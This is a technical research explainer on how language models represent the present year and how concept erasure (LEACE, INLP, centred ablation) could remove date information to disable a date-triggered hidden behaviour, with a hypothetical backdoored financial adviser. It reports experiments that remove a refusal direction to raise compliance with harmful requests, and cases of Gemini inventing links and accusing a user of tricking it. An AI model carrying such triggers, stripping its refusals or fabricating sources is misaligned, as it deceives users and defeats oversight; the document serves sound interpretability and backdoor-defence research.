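In the early layers, the direction responds to four-digit numbers whether or not they are dates. Copying it from the number 1945 in a sum makes the model treat a future year as past. This works less well in later layers, which Van Adrichem and colleagues take as a sign that the representation becomes specific to dates. But copying from real years in capitals also works less well there, so some of the decline may come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

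The middle column suggests another change with depth. All of these swaps had to change a past-tense prompt to the present tense, so a random direction would presumably have scored close to zero. The peak of 46% means that words like "Amsterdam" changed the tense almost half the time, though the researchers call it worse than guessing. By layer 16, the direction apparently represents something closer to the tense of the upcoming verb than to the year.

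The years in these prompts ranged from 1000 to 4000, so most pairs were centuries apart. A direction that only distinguished smaller numbers from larger ones could pass the test. The experiment shows that the model uses this direction to choose a tense, but it doesn't show that the direction can separate 2023 from 2026.

A rougher method gave compatible results. The researchers zeroed the output of the attention modules or the MLPs at one token, across five layers at a time, and measured how far the balance between tenses moved. Across 70 prompts, the largest effects came from early layers at the year and late layers at the final word. This resembles how models recall facts, by looking up an attribute of a name and moving it to the position where it is used. The last digit mattered more for future years than for past years.

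### No common mechanism for the stated answer

The same knockouts gave no clear result for the declarative year. The team tested ten variants of each of four wordings, "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:", and measured changes in the probability of the first part of the year, such as "202". The tokens and layers that mattered tended to be the same within one wording but varied between wordings. Often the most influential position was the first token of the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because attention heads tend to direct attention there when they don't need it elsewhere.

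This is weaker evidence than the positive result for tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't run the more precise search for a direction on the declarative task. Their measure also can't distinguish 2021 from 2024, because both start with "202". They appear to have used the base model, with worked examples in the prompt to get it to give a year, but the declarative year settles only in fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model might have a more consistent mechanism than the one they found.

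### Attempts to move the present

If the two years share a mechanism, changing one should change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways to give versions of OLMo2-1B a new current year.

The simplest was a system prompt of the form "The current year is 2041". They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model fine-tuned with such a system prompt gave the requested year in 94.6% of cases. Without that training, a comparable model managed 50.7%. The associative year matched the request in 1.7% of cases with the training and 1.4% without it. (A separate table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the trained model, 94.0% and 2.0%.)

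Even the 1.7% success rate overstates how well the method works. It amounts to 6 of the 351 years, and the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt. Most of the successes must therefore have come from requests for a year close to the model's existing associative year.

Their second method was the fine-tuning on shifted years, and their third was weight editing, which directly changes a small part of the weights. To change the declarative year, they used a technique for rewriting a single fact. To change the associative year, they used a related technique for rewriting many facts at once and trained it on sentence openings such as "During 2035 she", completed in the tense that the new present would require. The test sentences used different words.

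In the following table, the first year in each cell is the declarative year and the second is the associative year:

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
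| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The two kinds of weight edit give the clearest separation, since each moved the year it targeted and left the other near 2023. The tense edit came within six years of all eight targets. But its training sentences covered most of the years between the old present and the new one, so the edit may have changed the tense year by year without moving any internal marker of "now".

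Fine-tuning gave a less tidy result. It could not pull the associative year back before 2020, but it carried it forward to 2040 and 2050. Van Adrichem and colleagues say that it works only near the original present, which doesn't quite fit the 2050 result. Their other measure, the associative cross-entropy, explains why that forward movement shouldn't count for much:

$$\text{ACE} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \log p_y(\text{correct tense})$$

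Here the correct tense is past for years before the target and present or future from the target onwards, and the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The illustrative table above scores about 0.36 for a target of 2023. A model that always split its probability evenly would score 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and perfect tenses would score 0. The edit of the tenses scored 0.10 or less for every target. The models fine-tuned towards 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse than an even split. Their tense first changed near the requested year, but across the whole range their verbs didn't fit that year as the present.

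### Larger and newer models

A model with 1 billion parameters might simply be too small to apply a date consistently. The team therefore repeated the prompting test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The figures are the percentages of the 351 requested years that each model matched exactly:

| Model | Declarative | Associative |
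|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B provide the strongest evidence for two separate presents, because they always gave the requested year but almost never changed tense at that year. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting can't reliably shift the associative year, even in larger models. They are right about reliability, but the table shows that a prompt can sometimes shift it. Qwen 3.5 27B changed tense at exactly the requested year for more than half of the targets, which a model stuck near its cutoff couldn't do. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the associative year matched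 the requested year more often than the declarative year did, slightly in one model and considerably in the other.

Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with model size, so it's hard to predict what a much larger model would do. A stated date influences both years in at least some models, but each model has to be tested separately.

### Models that disbelieve the date

Neither measurement tests whether a model accepts a date as real. Models in public use have repeatedly failed to accept real dates since late 2025. In a September 2025 post that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Google's Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future. Its documented cutoff was June 2025, so a model can get the present wrong even when its training data should cover the date.

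According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Gemini 3 had no internet connection when it insisted to Andrej Karpathy that the year was still 2024 and accused him of tricking it. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

A model can doubt the current date even when it has been told what it is. In the reasoning reproduced in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Gemini 3.0 Pro had search results and a stated date in February 2026. Asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or the user wanted predictions, then decided to answer as though that date were the present. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model also doubted that GPT-5 existed, and that in another conversation its reasoning denied that Gemini 3 itself existed.

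Users of Google's tools have reported practical consequences. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes a coding agent that offered to add references to a website, invented the links, and then explained why it took 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user working links. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, another user describes showing the model a picture of a log with a 2026 date, which the model treated as a bug. A reply recommended stating the current date in the prompt.

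These are individual reports, and the reasoning Google displays is a summary that may not reflect what the model computed. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced the habit to the answers used in fine-tuning. The team also mixed answers from Gemini with answers from another source in different proportions, and date confusion rose smoothly with the share from Gemini. This suggests the behaviour doesn't depend on a few decisive examples.

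Disbelief about the date may not be peculiar to Gemini either. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's Gemma models and Qwen3.5-27B, and found that the Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The commenter gave no figures. If the finding is right, a model can repeat a year on request and still doubt it, since Qwen3.5-27B had a perfect declarative score in the prompting test.

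Other errors look similar, but they come from using the current year incorrectly rather than doubting it. In January 2026, Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* reported that Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had all denied that 2027 was next year. All three correctly gave the current year as 2026 in the same answers, and ChatGPT and Claude then corrected themselves. Gemini 3, the model best known for doubting the date, answered correctly.

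### Which present would an erasure remove?

"The sense of the present" therefore covers at least two mechanisms, and anyone erasing it has to specify which one they are targeting. The direction in OLMo2-7B is the only concrete target so far. It is tied to the year mentioned in the sentence, so swapping it makes the model treat 1850 as 3200 without changing what the model treats as the present. Erasing it should impair the model's ability to choose between past and future tense for a given year. It might not erase a representation of "now", because the model may not have one at that point. The associative present could consist entirely of links between years and tenses in the weights.

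The declarative year, the one a model gives when asked, has no such target yet. A developer can use a system prompt or fine-tuning to change it, but van Adrichem and colleagues found no site in the activations that worked for all the wordings they tried. If erasing the tense direction left a model unable to tell past from future, that would not show that the model had also lost its declarative year.

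A trigger that depends on a stated year may need neither mechanism, because the year is already in the text. If the prompt contains "Today is 4 May 2031", the model wouldn't have to compare 2031 with a default present, choose a tense or be able to name the current year. A stated year can also affect one behaviour without affecting another. With a system prompt for 2041, OLMo2-1B named 2041 as the current year but still changed tense at 2024.

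Even so, erasing the tense direction might disable such a trigger by accident. In the early layers, that direction carries information about four-digit numbers, including those in sums, so an edit applied to every token could also damage the 2031 that the trigger depends on. If the behaviour stopped because the model had lost part of a number, the experiment would provide little evidence about its sense of the present.

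## How is a concept erased from a model's activations?

Researchers erase a concept by finding a direction that encodes it and editing the activations so that their position along that direction no longer depends on the concept.

### Finding a direction and removing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two groups of prompts, for example with early and late dates, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. If the prompts differ only in their dates, most of what they have in common cancels. Another way is to train a linear probe to tell the groups apart and use its weights as the direction. The two methods usually give different directions, because the probe's weights are chosen to separate the groups as well as possible. A probe may therefore put weight on a coordinate that has the same average in both groups, if that coordinate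 helps cancel noise in another.

Given a direction $r$ of length 1, the standard edit subtracts an activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (4, 2)$. The projection $x \cdot r$ is $2.4 + 1.6 = 4$, so the edit subtracts $4r = (2.4, 3.2)$ and leaves $(1.6, -1.2)$, whose projection onto $r$ is zero. Another version resets the projection to its average $m$ over some set of prompts:

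$$x' = x - (x \cdot r - m)\,r$$

With an average of 3, the edit subtracts only $r$ itself and leaves $(3.4, 1.2)$.

Either way, every activation ends up with the same projection, so a probe that reads only along $r$ can't recover the date. But later layers still use the result, and a projection of zero may never have occurred in training. Suppose projections of 2 and 4 correspond to the years 2000 and 2040, with the other years evenly spaced. The activation $(4, 2)$ then corresponds to 2040. Resetting its projection to the average, 3, changes the year to 2020, but setting it to zero changes the year to 1960. The replacement value is the constant $d_0$ in the causal hypothesis, and it determines whether a date-triggered behaviour stays off or on after erasure. Averaging over prompts from the training period is safer than using zero.

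Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured how much the starting point matters for refusal. In eight chat models, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful requests, and removed the resulting direction after the last layer. At that point, the effect on the output has an exact form. Up to a positive factor, the edit changes the scores $\ell$ that the model gives to possible next tokens as follows:

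$$\ell(h') \propto \ell(h) - \sqrt{d}\,\kappa(h)\,f$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $f$ is a fixed list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, and $\kappa(h)$ is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. The edit has no effect only if this cosine is zero. But activations at the last layer cluster far from the origin, around a component that nearly all prompts share. If the refusal direction overlaps with that component, the edit also changes harmless answers.

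Resetting the projection to the average for harmless prompts is one remedy. Dang and Ngo propose another, centred ablation, which first removes the shared component from the direction and then sets the projection to zero. In this table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with in fluent text, and the second is the percentage of harmless answers that changed substantially:

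| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Reset to average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.7 / – | 52.3 / 35.2 | 53.9 / 41.0 | 50.1 / 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 / – | 33.6 / 45.8 | 65.5 / 72.8 | 62.6 / 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.7 / – | 10.3 / 44.2 | 69.1 / 71.7 | 56.7 / 25.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.1 / – | 14.4 / 73.2 | 13.9 / 72.2 | 14.0 / 32.8 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction barely overlaps with the shared component, and the three edits performed about equally well. In the Llama models, setting the projection to zero hardly reduced refusal. Resetting it to the average worked but changed most harmless answers, because it also removed the prompt-to-prompt variation in the shared component. Gemma 2 9B repeated itself on half the harmful requests after the zeroing edit, compared with 1% after centred ablation.

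These results apply only to the last layer, where no attention heads remain to spread the change. Date erasure would have to act on much earlier layers, and Dang and Ngo make no claim about those.

They also compared a difference of means with probe-like weights. On Gemma 2 9B, the best linear classifier they tried scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 95% of the time, compared with 71% for the difference of means. Yet removing the classifier's direction had the least effect of any direction fitted in that comparison. Compliance with harmful requests reached only 23.8% in Qwen2.5 7B, 16.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.9% in Gemma 2 9B. The classifier's direction mostly affected the scores of tokens unrelated to refusal. So the probe that predicts the date most accurately may give a poor direction for erasing it.

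### From repeated projection to LEACE

Removing a probe's direction often fails to hide the concept from a second probe. Suppose the averages for early and late dates differ by $(2, 0)$, and the first probe's weights point along $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the component along $r$ leaves a difference of $(1.28, -0.96)$. The averages are still 1.6 apart, down from 2, and a second probe can use that difference to tell early dates from late ones.

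Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the process. It trains a linear classifier, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains another on what remains, until no classifier does better than guessing. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. After twenty rounds had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

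LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) erases a concept in a single step. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average activation. The "if" direction has a short proof. For any convex loss, which includes the usual ones, a linear classifier's average loss on a category is at least its loss at that category's average activation. If all the averages are equal, the classifier gives the same output at each of them, so it can't beat a constant guess.

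Many edits make the averages equal, including simple removal of the difference of means when there are two categories. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$x' = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The formula subtracts the overall average, then applies $W$, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part correlated with the concept, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation. For two categories whose averages differ by $\delta$, with overall average $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

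$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the output of a linear probe with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. LEACE uses this probe to calculate how far to move each activation, but moves it along the difference of means. This sets the probe's output to its average rather than to zero. For the 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

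The guarantee of perfect erasure is exact, but it holds only for the examples used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe trained on those examples scores at chance by construction, so the test is informative only on new examples.

For dates, the result also depends on how the years are labeled. If LEACE treats the year as a number, it only guarantees that a linear regression scored by squared error can't predict the year. A classifier might still separate late years from early ones. Suppose a coordinate has the values −1, 2, 0, −2 and 1 for the years 2022 to 2026. Its covariance with the year is zero, so this version of LEACE wouldn't change it. Yet it averages 0.5 before 2024 and −0.5 after, so a classifier can use it. Treating each year as its own category avoids the problem, because LEACE then makes all the yearly averages equal,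 and so the averages of any groups of years are equal too. Erasing 35 years this way can remove up to 34 dimensions.

### What nonlinear probes can still recover

Activations for early and late dates can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose a coordinate is always 1 for early dates, and is 0 or 2 equally often for late ones. Both averages are 1, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. But the distance from 1 separates the dates perfectly, and a small neural network can compute it, as can the model's own MLPs, which are also nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering a concept while preserving the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

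*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains a series of small networks to erase a concept. Each network lowers the dependence between the activations and the concept a little further while trying to keep other information readable. The method measures dependence with HSIC, which, with a suitable choice of functions, is zero only if two variables are statistically independent. Earlier methods applied linear erasure in a space of nonlinear functions chosen in advance, so a probe that uses other functions could still recover the concept.

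Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder $e$ that strips out the concept and a decoder $d$ that has to rebuild the original activation when given the concept $c$ separately. The training loss is

$$\|x - d(e(x), c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X), C)$$

The first term penalises the loss of anything except the concept, and the second penalises any trace of the concept in the encoder's output. If the reconstruction is perfect and the output is fully independent of the concept, no method can recover the concept from that output. Training only approximates these conditions. The theory also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. This assumption fits dates poorly, because a text from 2031 will mention different products and politicians from one written in 2019.

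The decoder could be useful for date triggers because later layers need activations in the original format. One could encode each prompt's activation and decode it with the same early year. Simai and colleagues convert representations from one concept value to another this way, but their main example is hiding gender in biographies, and they don't test dates.

### When the date goes with the topic

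The correlation between dates and topics also causes trouble for linear erasure. Consider again the adviser that recommends a particular bank when the year is late and the question is about money. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of late and early prompts that concern money. Suppose an erasure makes the average activation independent of the date within each topic, so that it is $m_1$ for all money questions and $m_0$ for all others. The averages for late and early prompts then differ by

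$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

To hide the date from linear classifiers across all prompts as well, this difference has to be zero. If late prompts mention money more often than early ones, that requires $m_1 = m_0$, and then no linear classifier can read the topic. He and colleagues prove the general result for any two associated yes-or-no labels. An eraser like LEACE, which enforces only the overall condition, must therefore damage the topic information or leave the date linearly readable within topics. In the second case, the adviser's trigger could use the remaining date information.

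He and colleagues tested this on image models, not language models. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, information about the erased attribute survived within groups in all four encoders they tried. In chest X-rays, a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE makes the averages equal within each group and recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE loses. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, SPLINCE, as removing the activations' covariance with the concept while keeping their covariance with a chosen task. When the task and concept are associated, keeping the covariance with the task guarantees that some information about the concept remains within groups.

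The original LEACE paper reports what looks like the same effect. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier trained before the erasure to predict each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the gap between its success rates for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The new classifier probably learned to use gender information that remained within professions. Fine-tuning a model after a date erasure could restore a date trigger in the same way.

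Researchers can reduce this problem by fitting a date eraser on prompts where every topic has the same mix of dates, such as identical questions with different years. They should still test whether the date is detectable within each topic, because dates can shift activations in opposite directions in two topics, and those shifts can cancel in the overall average.

### Other ways to intervene

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it shifts the activations for different dates but keeps the differences between them. If an early date has a projection of 3 on $r$ and a late one has 5, subtracting $2r$ gives 1 and 3, which are still 2 apart. A trigger with a fixed threshold might stop firing, but the activations still contain the information that distinguishes the dates.

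Zeroing an attention head deletes everything the head writes, whether or not it concerns dates. The year also stays at its original position, where other heads can read it. Suppressing a learned feature is usually more selective. To find these features, researchers train a second network to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Setting one feature to zero changes only the activations in which it is active, but if several features encode the year, the others still carry it.

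Editing the weights to project $r$ out of everything that any component writes to the residual stream has the same effect as setting the projection onto $r$ to zero at every layer, and it makes the change permanent. The weight edits from the previous section instead changed what the model does with a year and left the year itself in the activations.

### How an erasure can fail

After an edit erases the date, later layers may read it again from the prompt. For example, if the edit removes the year at layer 10, but only at the last token of "Today is 4 May 2031. What should I do with my savings?", an attention head in layer 11 can copy it from the position of "2031", which the edit didn't change. Editing every position prevents this, but later layers can still rebuild a date from nonlinear traces that the edit leaves. If the edit covers only the prompt, any year the model writes in its reasoning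 also reintroduces the date.

Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser for the first layer, run the edited activations through that layer, fit the next eraser on the result, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

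They tested scrubbing with parts of speech and measured how well the models then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL is an older linear method that ignores correlations between coordinates:

| | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from token frequencies | 2.90 | 2.66 |

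Scrubbing parts of speech left Pythia 6.9B performing worse than a method that ignores context altogether. Parts of speech matter in every sentence, so scrubbing a year might do much less damage, but Belrose and colleagues leave tests of narrower concepts to future work.

An erasure also fails if the concept occupies more dimensions than the edit removes, as a curved representation of years may. What remains can be hard to find, as it was for refusal in Gemma 2 9B. After centred ablation, the model stopped opening with a refusal, but 116 of 240 answers then changed the subject or began to moralise. Dang and Ngo found a second direction, nearly perpendicular to the first, that separated these answers from compliant ones. Removing only the second direction had no effect, and switching between the two worked no better than centred ablation alone.

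The removed direction may also carry unrelated information, as the tense direction in OLMo2-7B does about numbers in sums. The difference between LEACE and SAL in the table suggests how much unrelated information a cruder edit can destroy. Standard tests may miss this damage. Dang and Ngo's edits changed models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by at most 0.7 points, but one edit substantially changed 88% of Gemma 2 2B's answers to harmless requests.

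To check whether any date information survives, researchers should train a new probe after the edit, using activations from later layers and several token positions, and test it on new prompts. They should try both linear and nonlinear probes. To find out whether the edit damaged anything else, they need free-form answers to questions unrelated to dates.

### Controls for a causal claim

If removing a date direction stops a behaviour, the behaviour may have depended on the date, or the edit may have disrupted the model. The usual check is to remove a random direction instead and see whether the behaviour also stops. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, removing a random direction left compliance with harmful requests almost unchanged, at 12.5% in Qwen2.5 7B compared with 11.7% without any edit.

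Removing a random direction is a weaker check than it seems. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation's projection onto a random direction is about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes almost nothing. The projection onto a direction fitted to real data is usually far larger. For a fair comparison, the random edit should move each activation by the same distance as the date edit, not just remove the same number of dimensions.

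If removing the date has no effect on the trigger, the code may be faulty, so a negative result needs a control. Removing the refusal direction, which is known to affect behaviour, from the same model with the same code would show whether the code can change behaviour at all.

Another useful control is a direction that failed validation. It comes from the same procedure and the same kind of data but doesn't predict the behaviour well on new examples. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used one in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* to study why models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and computed the average difference between activations before the model gave in and before it kept its answer. To pass validation, a direction had to rank the two outcomes correctly at least 70% of the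 time on questions left out of the fitting, and do clearly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels.

They then removed the direction at every layer in three models:

| Model | Validation score | Answers reversed, before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
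| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only removing the highest-scoring direction had a clear effect, and even then nearly three quarters of the reversals remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether removing its direction matters. The evidence for that is thin, because the interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B includes −4.8, so removing the failed direction might have had just as large an effect. That direction also comes from a different model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the direction's quality from that of model size. The null result for Llama is firmer, since its interval excludes a reduction that large.

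The conclusion is consistent with Dang and Ngo's finding about the best classifier, because Aamir and Bin Adil compared one kind of direction across models, while Dang and Ngo compared several kinds within each model. A low score may indicate that a difference of means is useless, but a classifier's weights aren't necessarily the right thing to remove just because the classifier scores well.

In Aamir and Bin Adil's positive control, the same fitting procedure perfectly separated conversations with pushback from those without it in all eight models, which shows that the procedure can find a direction when there is one. They didn't remove that direction, so the control doesn't show whether the removal step worked in Llama. They also found that lower numerical precision changed about one outcome in ten, enough to hide an effect of five points, so they ran every model at full 32-bit precision.

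How researchers score outputs can also create an apparent effect. When Gemma 2 9B's answers became repetitive in Dang and Ngo's study, one automatic judge labelled 1.7% of them harmful and another 98.3%. The two mostly agreed on fluent answers. An adviser model that can only repeat a single word will also stop recommending its bank, so a test of date erasure should count the behaviour as removed only if the answers are still fluent.

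## What does disabling temporal components do to ordinary date-dependent answers?

If the causal hypothesis is right, erasing the date will also damage ordinary answers that depend on it. Researchers have tested something close to this by disabling the attention heads or features that a model uses to recall dated facts, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004. The models then got more dated facts wrong, while most models' scores on timeless facts stayed about the same. The loss on dated facts ranged from about a tenth of the score to more than half. These tests covered only factual recall, which is just one of the things a model needs a date for.

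### How a stated year selects a fact

"Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct completions, and the year determines which one is right. Adding "In 2010" selects Real Madrid, while "In 2020" selects Juventus. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced how the year changes the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama. Every prompt had the form "In [year], [subject] [relation]", with a year from 2010 to 2020. They kept only subjects for which the model gave at least two different correct answers for different years, showing that it used the year.

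The first experiments used attention knockouts, which stop every head at a chosen position from attending to the year. Each knockout covered nine neighbouring layers, and its effect was measured as the drop in the probability of the correct answer. When the tokens of the name couldn't attend to the year, the drop was largest for knockouts in the early to middle layers. When the last token of the prompt ("for") couldn't, the drop began with knockouts in the middle layers. Stopping "played" from attending to the year made little difference.

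Information about the year reaches the answer by two routes. On the subject-mediated route, it passes from the year to the name's tokens and then to the last token of the prompt. On the direct route, it passes straight from the year to the last token.

To find out how the year affects the model's representation of the name, Niwa and colleagues patched the residual stream at the name's last token. For example, they ran the 2020 prompt but replaced the vector at "Ronaldo" with the one from the 2010 prompt. These patches raised the score of the answer for the copied year, lowered the score of the original answer, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. By the middle layers, the vector evidently represents something like "Ronaldo in 2010".

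The year might achieve this by adding the same vector to every name. If $h_i(t)$ is the state of subject $i$ in a prompt with year $t$, that would mean

$$h_i(t) \approx h_i(\bar t) + \tau(t, \bar t)$$

where the offset $\tau$ depends on the two years but not on the subject. The researchers estimated $\tau$ from other subjects, as the average difference between their states for the same two years. They then stopped all later tokens from reading the year, inserted either the true state or the state predicted by the offset, and measured how far the model's preference moved from one year's answer towards the other's. A value of 1 would be the full distance:

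| Model | True state | Shared offset | Offset as share of true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 25% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 26% |
| DeepSeek (Llama 8B) | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0% |

A general year offset thus recovers at most about a quarter of the effect. Simple erasure methods remove directions like $\tau$, which is a difference of means, but removing $\tau$ from the name's vector would probably leave most of the year's influence on the answer. LEACE could fail in the same way if fitted across many subjects, since it equalises the average for each year but not the shifts that differ between subjects. Editing at the year's own tokens, before their information reaches the name, would be more likely to work.

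On the direct route, the last token receives information about the year but not yet an answer. Niwa and colleagues took the information the last token had received from the year in one run and added it to the other run. This moved the preference 37 to 49% of the way, but almost all of the effect disappeared when they kept the MLP outputs at that position fixed at their original values. MLPs in the upper layers apparently turn the year into a preference for one club. A general date direction may do more damage at the last token than at the name, but Niwa and colleagues tested the shared offset only at the name.

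The year affects the answer through two parallel routes, one through the name's tokens and one directly to the last token. The researchers let only the name, only the last token, or both receive information from the year, and measured how much each setup helped the correct answer. The separate gains added up to within 5% of the combined gain in three models and fell 7% short of it in the DeepSeek model. Together, the two routes accounted for 69 to 90% of the year's total effect, and the rest went through other tokens. Removing the year from the name's tokens did not strengthen the direct route.

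How much each route contributes depends on the question. The subject-mediated route supplied 64 to 75% of the combined gain for political offices but only 20 to 46% for sports teams. An erasure that cuts one route could therefore damage answers about presidents and leave answers about footballers mostly intact, or the reverse. Word order also matters because information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Who did Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the year can't affect how the model represents the name. Niwa and colleagues limit their claims to English prompts in which the year comes first.

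One of their controls suggests caution in looking for "date heads", because a head can react to the year without mattering much to the answer. They selected the heads whose attention to the name changed most when they changed the relation, for example from "played for" to "was attending". Removing what these heads read from the name changed the top answer in 52 to 67% of prompts. When they did the same with heads that were more sensitive to a change of year, only 2 to 5% of answers changed, fewer than with randomly chosen heads of similar strength.

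### Zeroing the temporal heads

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that models use for dated facts but not for timeless ones. They treated each model as a graph in which heads and MLPs are nodes and each edge carries the output of one to another. For an edge $e$ and a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and correct answer $o_T$ in year $T$, the score is

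$$S(e,T) = \log p(o_T \mid s,r,T) - \log p_{-e}(o_T \mid s,r,T)$$

where $p_{-e}$ is the probability after removing the edge. A gradient-based method identified the important edges, and those above a threshold formed a circuit for that fact and year.

A temporal head is an attention head that appears in nearly all of the circuits built for facts tied to 1999, 2004 and 2009, and in none of those built for timeless facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle. Llama 2 7B had two (head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18), and Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini had one each. The circuits only partly reproduce the full model's performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the circuits for year-specific facts averaged 55 in Llama 2 and 41 in Qwen.

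The team then set these heads' output to zero. For dated facts, the score is the probability of the correct answer compared with answers that were right in other years. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz scored with F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer:

| Model | Heads zeroed | Dated facts (%) | Timeless facts (%) | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
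| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

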